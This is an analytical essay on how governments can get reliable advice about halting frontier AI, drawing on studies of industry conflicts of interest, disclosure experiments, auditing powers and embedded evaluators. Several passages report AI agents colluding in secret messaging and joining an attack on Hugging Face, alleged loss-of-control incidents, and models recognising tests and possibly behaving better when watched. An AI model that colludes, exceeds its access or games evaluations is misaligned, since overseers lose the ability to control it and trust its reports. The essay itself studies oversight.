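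The argument fails if the government doesn't know whether the developer has a test result. Ronald Dye showed this in 1985 for company managers who may or may not have private information about their firm's value. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the developer ran the test, and the government can't tell whether it did. A developer with a bad result can now pretend to have none, so it discloses any result below 0.67 and conceals the rest. Half of all silent developers then have no result, with an average danger of 0.5, and the other half are hiding one, with an average danger of 0.83. The government's best response to silence is a restriction of 0.67, the average of the two. That is too lenient for a developer whose test showed a danger of 0.95, and too strict for one that never ran the test, whose average danger is 0.5.

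A government benefits from knowing which tests a developer has run, even before it sees the results. This is one argument for requiring disclosure and for having outside evaluators work inside the companies. METR and Redwood Research could disclose weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems because they had reviewed those systems themselves. A government that relied on OpenAI's own reports might not have known to ask about them.

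Dye's model treats having evidence as a matter of luck, but a developer chooses which tests to run. If a bad result could bring a halt, the company has a reason not to run the test, which would leave it with nothing to conceal. It could also run ten tests and hand over only the five it passed, which would be misleading even if each result were accurate.

Another way to get at hidden evidence is to hear both sides. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose a government hires one investigator to look for reasons both to halt and to continue. If the investigator finds strong reasons on both sides, they cancel out and policy stays the same, just as it would if the investigator had found nothing. A government that can reward investigators only according to the final decision therefore can't reward thorough work without also rewarding idleness. It does better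 to hire an advocate for each side and reward each when the decision goes that advocate's way, since each then has a reason to search hard.

This supports hearing a developer alongside a committed opponent instead of looking for one adviser with no stake. But both need to be able to look for evidence, because each has a reason to conceal whatever hurts its case. A campaigner for a halt cannot test a model that only OpenAI holds, and without access can only comment on the company's case, not investigate it.

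### What financial ties do to experts' conclusions

The largest measured effect of an interest on advice comes from tobacco. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles on whether passive smoking is harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews (13%). Barnes and Bero controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that only the industry tie predicted its conclusion.

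The pattern seems to have continued with newer products. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes. Among studies whose authors had no financial conflict, 95.1% found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of studies funded by tobacco companies. The 7.7% must come from a small number of studies, since the analysis covered only 94 publications, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

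This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since tobacco companies could have picked researchers who already doubted the harm. The difference hardly matters to an official deciding how much weight to give a review, because the industry tie predicts the conclusion either way.

Drug research shows a smaller effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) pooled papers that compared drug and medical device studies run or sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 industry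 studies would. Industry studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The team rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and on conclusions as low. It had too few papers on side effects to tell whether sponsorship affected those findings.

Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks for sound method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment. So the tilt in their results came from something the checks did not measure. A company may compare its drug with a weak rival, leave a disappointing trial unpublished or sponsor trials only of drugs it has good reason to expect to work. The last would not be a bias, and the review's data can't separate it from the others. But the review also found that written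 conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, which is harder to explain innocently.

Clinical trials favour the sponsor less often when industry shares the cost with other funders. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures are high partly because these were highly cited trials, and doctors cite successful drugs more than failed ones.

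Government advisory panels are a closer comparison for advice on a halt, because their members recommend decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs, and it can reject their advice. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, matched the votes of 1,379 members with the financial interests they had reported. The data covered 15,739 votes at 379 meetings over 15 years.

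Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. For members who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds were almost five times as high as for members with no ties. If a member with no ties would vote for the company half the time, a member with a financial interest only in that company would do so about 60% of the time, and a member who sat only on its advisory boards about 83% of the time. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no ties.

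Biased members don't always change a committee's decision. An earlier study by the campaign group Public Citizen, reported in the trade publication Pink Sheet, examined 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. It found only a "weak relationship" between some conflicts and votes, and excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper with a similar conclusion. These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's, because one member's bias matters little if most of the others have no stake and the vote isn't close. A government that takes advice from the heads of five AI companies has no independent majority to outvote them.

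### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can discount the advice. This works in Crawford and Sobel's model because the government knows the adviser's bias, b, and corrects for it perfectly, but people correct for bias less accurately.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. The 147 participants were students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and made their own guess. They always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The second kind of adviser had a conflict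 of interest, which the researchers disclosed to half of the estimators concerned, in large bold type right under the advice. Cain gives these averages for jars whose true value averaged $18.16:

| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
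| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their suggestions by about $3 over what they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict by about $7. Estimators discounted the advice more after the warning, but not enough to offset the extra inflation. Their guesses became less accurate, and they earned less while the advisers earned more, although the differences in earnings were just short of statistically significant.

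Almost everyone in the experiment undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth by accident. The researchers therefore ran a second version with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to handwrite a disclosure suggested $255,000. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators still earned less when they knew about the conflict, even though each pair worked together for four rounds and learned the true price after some of them.

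*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes later experiments that lend some support to two explanations. Some advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, though a smaller group becomes more careful. Disclosure also seems to ease the conscience, since participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had been warned. Listeners, meanwhile, find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. In an unpublished experiment that Cain recounts, 112 students guessed quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. The figure strongly influenced their answers, and telling them that its source was trying to push them in that direction made no significant difference.

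Disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to take bad advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which advisers gained if someone chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery, 52% of listeners complied if the conflict was hidden and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Listeners who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The effect shrank when the disclosure came from someone else, when listeners decided in private and when they had time to think.

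Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these studies make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain wrote much of the research that is pessimistic about disclosure, so he isn't neutral.

The problem is probably smaller for governments than the experiments suggest. Officials don't need to be told that OpenAI would lose money from a halt. They have staff and time, and a minister is less likely than a student to feel awkward about doubting a company. But an official who knows that Altman has a stake must still guess how far it shifts his advice. A second opinion helps only under demanding conditions. In one of the 2011 studies, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. According to Loewenstein and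 colleagues, this worked only if people heard both at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

### From tobacco and drugs to AI companies

A developer's bias differs from one question to the next, so a company's advice can be useful on some questions and useless on others. A short pause in training would do Anthropic relatively little harm, and the company might prefer a pause only somewhat shorter than the one the government wants. A permanent shutdown, however, would end its business. Amodei opposes stopping in all but the most extreme case, so officials learn little from his opposition.

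Tobacco is probably too harsh a comparison. Its manufacturers spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about theirs and would suffer from a catastrophe like anyone else. Drug companies are a closer match, since they want a profitable product but would also lose by selling a deadly one. But drug trials follow established methods, and a regulator examines the results before approving a drug. AI safety tests are much newer and give developers more freedom to choose what to measure. If sponsorship tilts results by about a quarter in a field with strict methods, it could well tilt them more in AI.

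Lundh and colleagues' review also suggests where to look for bias. An outside expert who confirmed that a developer had run each safety test correctly might still miss it. The expert would also need to know which tests the developer chose or dropped, and to read the results without relying on the developer's summary.

Pham-Kanter's reassuring result about members with several ties is the least likely to apply to a halt on frontier AI. When two drug companies compete, one often gains from the other's failure, so ties to both may cancel out. All frontier developers would lose from a halt, so a scientist who consults for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has three reasons to oppose one, though the same scientist might be fairly neutral about whether one company's model is safe to release. Ties can also be indirect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*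 (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined FDA panel members who speak for the public but work with groups that drug companies support, while rules on who may sit on a panel usually focus on the scientists.

Research on AI has mostly counted financial ties and has not yet measured how they affect conclusions. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, and that researchers cite these papers more than others. It counted only funding that authors acknowledged, which understates the industry's presence because companies' own employees write many AI papers. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) tracked that presence in language processing research by counting papers with at least one author from industry.

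A study like Barnes and Bero's would be possible for AI. Researchers could collect reviews of a disputed question, such as whether current training methods can produce a model that deceives its overseers. Readers who don't know who wrote each review could classify its conclusions, and the researchers could then compare authors with and without ties to developers. The results would be harder to interpret than those on passive smoking. People who think AI is safe have a reason to join a developer, but so do people who are frightened of it and want to make it safer, and the two groups could offset each other in the averages. AI also lacks anything like the medical evidence that eventually settled the argument about smoke, so a gap between insiders and outsiders would not show which group was wrong.

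## What only developers know, and how governments can obtain it

A government that stopped listening to developers because of their financial interests would lose information that only developers have about their unreleased models, their training plans, accidents inside their systems and how much of their research AI already does. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that most research happens inside the frontier companies, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast AI is improving.

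### What outsiders miss

The evaluator METR had a rare chance to measure that speed using a developer's internal information. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain.

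Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's equivalent figure was 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could still claim that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models rule that out. This matters for the timing of a halt. If models now advance as far in six months as they used to in a year, a warning that once gave officials a year to act gives them six months.

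Developers also hold records that can explain what went wrong in an incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could detect the break-in, but OpenAI held the records that could explain why it happened. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

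Other incidents became public because companies admitted them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Hugging Face revelations prompted a series of admissions, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. A government whose systems an agent enters may depend on the developer to tell it promptly, because the developer holds the log of what the agent did. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, but nobody outside OpenAI could have counted the incidents without the company's records.

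Developers don't always understand what they can see. OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but the company had used its own models to make the ratings. In informal polls, some staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

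Outsiders had been sceptical of such figures for months. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI helped Anthropic as much as it would help to have employees do everything four times as fast. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research, partly because the case relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

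The strongest reason for governments to hear from developers is that developers can see things outsiders can't. But they can share much of that information with people who have less to lose from a halt, which is a reason to prefer developers' evidence to their advice.

### Powers to demand information

Governments have five main ways to obtain what developers know:

| Method | What the examiner sees | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | Main weakness |
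|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory information request | Documents the regulator asks for | The public | The regulator | Officials must know what to ask for |
| Required audit | Records and systems the law covers | Usually the developer | Often the developer, from an approved list | Auditors want repeat business |
| State testing institute | Usually a model close to release | The public | The government | Little time and little view of training |
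| Staff testimony | What the witness happened to see | Nobody | Witnesses come forward themselves | Fear of dismissal |
| Embedded evaluator | Unreleased models, training records and staff | Donors or the developer | The developer | The developer can redact findings or end access |

The European Union has strong powers of the first kind. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company that provides a general-purpose model to hand over technical documents and any other information needed to check whether the company is obeying the law. If these are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. A company that refuses or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With annual turnover of $81 billion, Anthropic's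 rate in October, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion.

These powers are weakest over unreleased models, where developers know most. The Act covers models that companies put on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some that a company uses only internally. It might therefore not cover an unreleased model that helps to write its successor, although the Commission could argue that this work is essential to the company's products. Officials also need to know what to ask for, and before July nobody at the Commission would have thought to request the messages that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were sending one another.

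An auditor can look for problems that a regulator hasn't thought of. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Illinois requires audits under SB 315, which Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, instead offered developers a defence in some lawsuits as an incentive to have their AI models certified by private bodies approved by the state.

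A developer that pays for its own audit may look for a lenient auditor. Banks created the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis by paying credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let people report their misconduct. A register would help the state find and exclude bad auditors, but even good auditors would still depend on developers for their income.

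### Tests by state institutes

Government testers don't need developers as paying clients, but they have often relied on their voluntary cooperation. In 2024, for example, the US and UK AI safety institutes carried out their first joint evaluation, testing a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet under voluntary agreements. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the institutes used jailbreaks (prompts that evade a model's restrictions) to get answers the model should have refused to give.

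Government testers have also had little time. The UK institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release in September 2025, according to the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Private testers have had similar deadlines. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, spent eight days on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

An executive order by Trump calls on developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, points out that assessing a model in that time would take a great deal of expertise, which the government would have to pay for. She wants public investment in that expertise.

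Even with more time before release, tests of a finished model can still miss problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would gain work from embedded evaluation, but the timing supports its argument, because OpenAI had not released the model involved.

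Models can also recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo Research (2026) notes that recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated in their written reasoning about whether they were being tested. Evaluators can look for such remarks only if the developer lets them read the reasoning, and more capable models may leave fewer remarks to find. An institute that sees only a model's answers could therefore report that the model is safe without knowing that it had recognised the test.

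### Testimony by staff

Employees can reveal problems that no official knew to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). But an employee sees only part of a company and may hold a grudge or own its shares, so a government would want documents to support the account.

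Fear of dismissal is a bigger obstacle. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage others either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones.

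California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger. But it covers only staff whose job is to deal with the most serious risks, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone responsible inside the company. An engineer who confided in a private evaluator such as METR might have less protection under this law than one who wrote to the attorney general, even though METR would be more likely to understand the problem. Lawmakers could fix this by also protecting reports to approved evaluators.

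### What the embedded-evaluator pledges had produced by December 2026

In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in some talks had apparently softened.

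A week later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

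Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's access to the company with banking supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks. But METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't choose them or ask them to leave.

The evaluators also differ in how independent they are. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly, and the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

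OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower assignments for four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

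The fourth, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

The restrictions on evaluators support his view. Von Arx told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI can also redact evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI replies that no standards for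 embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

By early December the pledges had produced contracts, desks and some real access. The most revealing findings came from METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration. That study had begun well before the pledges, and McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded evaluators. Apollo's four months will end around March 2027.

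An outsider with access can add a lot to what a developer publishes. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration of R&D. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A government that relied only on the public report would have missed this disagreement.

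The public still can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an October review by METR, though it could have vetoed the review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review relied only on a report Anthropic had written itself. In these two cases, Anthropic redacted material only when the evaluators had seen a lot.

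McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second is a good reason not to publish them, since helping others build AI faster would increase the danger METR was measuring, but neither is a good reason to keep the evidence from a government. Drug regulators routinely read trade secrets in confidence, and officials could read METR's full report of about 100 pages the same way. They would need a legal right to it, because under the current terms Anthropic decides who sees what it has redacted.

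### Who would control a permanent overseer?

In June, Amodei proposed a more formal system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares frontier AI to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism.

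Under this approach, developers would provide what they know as evidence, and the government would decide. But the government would be acting late in development, because blocking a release does not stop training or internal use. Aviation is also an imperfect model, because the US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying their aircraft. AI regulators might likewise delegate tests to developers if they were as short of expertise. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

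According to Ramos, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2026 to focus on the governance of advanced AI. She says he and his team have been developing a different plan, in which a partnership between government and industry would set safety standards. Ramos objects that companies would have too much influence over how such a body is run, financed and organised. She also asks who would select Amodei's embedded evaluators, since so far Anthropic and OpenAI select them. She would prefer the government to call a pause itself and use the time to build an independent regulator.

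Amodei's June plan partly meets her objection, because the government would authorise the testers and could block a release. But a company can also weaken an overseer by helping to write the overseer's powers. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's leaked draft bill seemed to make it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's AI. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of the company with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. These decisions are evidence of good faith, but they don't settle how much say a regulated company should have over its regulator. A legislature could hear Anthropic's technical objections to a bill and still have its own lawyers draft it.

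### Industry engineers on the ozone committees

Governments have sometimes put industry engineers on the advisory body itself. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members set up technical committees for the chemicals' main uses, such as refrigeration, foams, solvents and firefighting. Engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals sat on these committees alongside officials and academics. They served as individuals rather than as delegates of their employers, and reported which uses could end, how soon and at what cost. Governments then set the deadlines.

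Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives these committees much of the credit for the treaty's success, because they drew out technical knowledge that companies had kept to themselves. Engineers from different firms could check one another's claims. If one said a process couldn't work without CFCs, the treaty's main target, another's firm might already have replaced them. In 1987 governments had agreed only to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s, but in 1992 developed countries agreed to end production by 1996.

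Having a substitute to sell helped the producers. DuPont, the largest, resisted early controls but announced in 1988, while it was developing replacements, that it would stop making CFCs. Some of these replacements, the HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them as well. A committee with many producers on it may be quick to abandon an old product but too lenient toward its replacement.

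Companies that only used the chemicals didn't need a substitute to sell. Electronics firms such as Northern Telecom had cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, and found they could wash the boards with water or solder them in ways that needed no cleaning. Many uses of halons, the firefighting gases, had no direct replacement. The committee found that a lot of the gas was released in tests and training or lost through leaks, and that users could recycle existing stocks for essential purposes. Developed countries stopped producing halons at the start of 1994.

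Progress was slower where a ban threatened people's livelihoods. American farmers relied on methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil, and many had no alternative that was as cheap and effective. In 2005, when developed countries were due to phase it out, the United States still had exemptions to use more than a third as much as it had in 1991. So the committees' success depended on most firms being able to stay in business, even if some had no new product to sell.

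The committees also had an easier question than whether to halt AI, because governments had already decided to cut the chemicals and a separate scientific panel assessed the damage to the ozone layer. Engineers from AI developers could do similar work once governments had decided on a halt, by advising on how to stop a training run safely or which safety research needs large models. They would have reason to cooperate with a short pause, but a permanent shutdown could leave their employers worse off than the farmers, who could still grow strawberries.

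## What makes an adviser independent

An adviser who has never worked for a developer may still depend on one. A professor may need OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased model, and a retired executive may own shares in Anthropic. Other advisers depend on the government. A US intelligence official, for example, answers to a president who wants the country to stay ahead in AI. A government looking for outside advice on a halt therefore needs to know about an adviser's investments and access to models, as well as who employs them.

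### Five tests

Independence means freedom from control or reward by those with a stake in the decision, whether they are companies or governments. Five questions cover most of the ways an adviser can lack it:

- Money: would the adviser gain or lose financially from a halt?
- Career prospects: who can offer the adviser a next job, grant or contract?
- Appointment: who chose the adviser, and who can dismiss them?
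- Access: whose permission does the adviser need to see the evidence?
- Prior commitment: has the adviser taken a public position that would be embarrassing to abandon?

These questions are about an adviser's position, not their honesty. Someone could fail all five and still give good advice, but a government couldn't easily tell. Independence doesn't make someone an expert either, so a person could do well on all five tests and still know too little about training runs to give useful advice.

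Researchers have measured how far money shifts experts' conclusions, and the effect can be large. The other four influences are harder to measure, and prior commitment is the hardest to judge. People who have studied AI risk for years have usually reached a view, so a rule against anyone with an opinion would favour people who had never thought about the subject. How much an adviser would lose by changing their mind matters more. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but he could say that the danger had fallen and remain a respected scientist, whereas the director of a campaign to halt AI would have to close the campaign.

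### Seven hard cases

| Adviser | Money | Career prospects | Appointment | Access | Prior commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee of a developer who holds shares | Loses if a halt cuts the share price | May want to return to the industry | Government can choose | Needs none for past work, but that knowledge ages | Varies: some left in protest, others defend the company |
| Academic with a developer's grant | Small personal stake, but staff may live on the grant | Needs the next grant | Government can choose | Often needs the developer's models or computing time | Published views, usually open to revision |
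| Evaluator that relies on a developer for access | Varies: METR takes no payment, Accenture does | Staff may move to a developer | Developer chooses | Developer can limit or end it | Often founded out of concern about AI |
| Chip company's engineer | Employer sells to developers and often pays partly in shares | Employer controls promotion | Employer often nominates | Knows the chips without asking a developer | Employer may have lobbied on the issue |
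| Intelligence official | Fixed salary | Depends on political superiors | President or minister | Has secret sources, which may reveal little about companies at home | Expected to support government policy |
| Campaigner for a halt | Donations depend on the cause | Reputation depends on the cause | Supporters or a board | Usually has none | Very strong |
| Business leader outside AI | Savings and company may depend on AI shares | May sit on boards with AI investors | Government can choose | Has none | Usually weak |

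Nobody in the table passes every test, but a government can fix some failures more easily than others, and financial interests are often the easiest. US conflict-of-interest law bars federal officials, including outside experts on temporary appointments, from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. The regulations exempt small holdings. In a matter that affects a whole industry, the limit is $25,000 of shares in any one listed company and $50,000 across all affected companies. A former Anthropic engineer with $3 million of shares would have to sell, stay out of the decision or obtain a waiver. Selling would remove the direct stake, although companies usually bar staff from selling for some months after a stock market listing.

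A legal right to inspect models would fix an evaluator's main weakness, which is that a developer can end its access. Public grants and computing time would make academics less dependent on developers. A small grant from a developer that ended three years ago is a minor problem, but a professor whose doctoral students are all funded by OpenAI depends on the company nearly as much as an employee does.

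Rules can't make a campaigner open-minded, but a government can still use one as an advocate against the developers. A chip engineer's conflict of interest matters more for some purposes than others. An engineer at Nvidia can explain how its chips communicate, but is a poor judge of whether to order a halt, because Nvidia would lose sales.

The intelligence official has the fewest financial conflicts of interest of the advisers in the table, but may have the least freedom to speak publicly. An analyst who disagrees with Jay Clayton's public rejection of a pause can say so in a classified memo, but few people outside the government would see it.

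A business leader from outside the AI industry may still have a financial stake in it through index funds. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up more than a quarter of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. If a halt cut their share prices by 30%, the index would fall by at least 7.5% even if no other share prices fell. Someone with $20 million in a fund that tracks the index would lose at least $1.5 million.

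US ethics rules treat owning a diversified fund as harmless because one company's performance barely affects the fund's value. That is reasonable when officials are deciding whether OpenAI may release a model, but much less reasonable when they are deciding whether to stop every developer at once, which could affect the whole fund. Professors and civil servants have retirement funds too, so a government can't exclude everyone with this kind of stake. It can ask business leaders about the economic cost of a halt, which they know something about, and ask others to assess the danger.

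### How advisory bodies handle conflicts

An advisory body can deal with a conflict of interest by keeping the person who has it off the body (exclusion), having them step aside from particular decisions (recusal), telling others about the conflict (disclosure), or appointing people with different interests and views (balanced membership).

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 relies mainly on balance to keep advisers independent. It governs most committees of outsiders that advise the president or federal agencies, and requires their membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It also requires safeguards so that neither "the appointing authority" nor "any special interest" inappropriately influences the advice. The mention of the appointing authority implies that a government can compromise its own advisers. Committees must normally meet in public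 and release their papers, with exceptions for state secrets and trade secrets.

In 2008 a federal appeals court held that "fairly balanced" was too vague a standard for judges to apply to a group of trade committees. The Act also doesn't bar people with conflicts of interest. A separate criminal law restricts members appointed for their own expertise, but it doesn't cover "representatives", who speak for an outside group. An agency could therefore appoint Sam Altman as a representative of AI developers without asking him to give up any interest in OpenAI.

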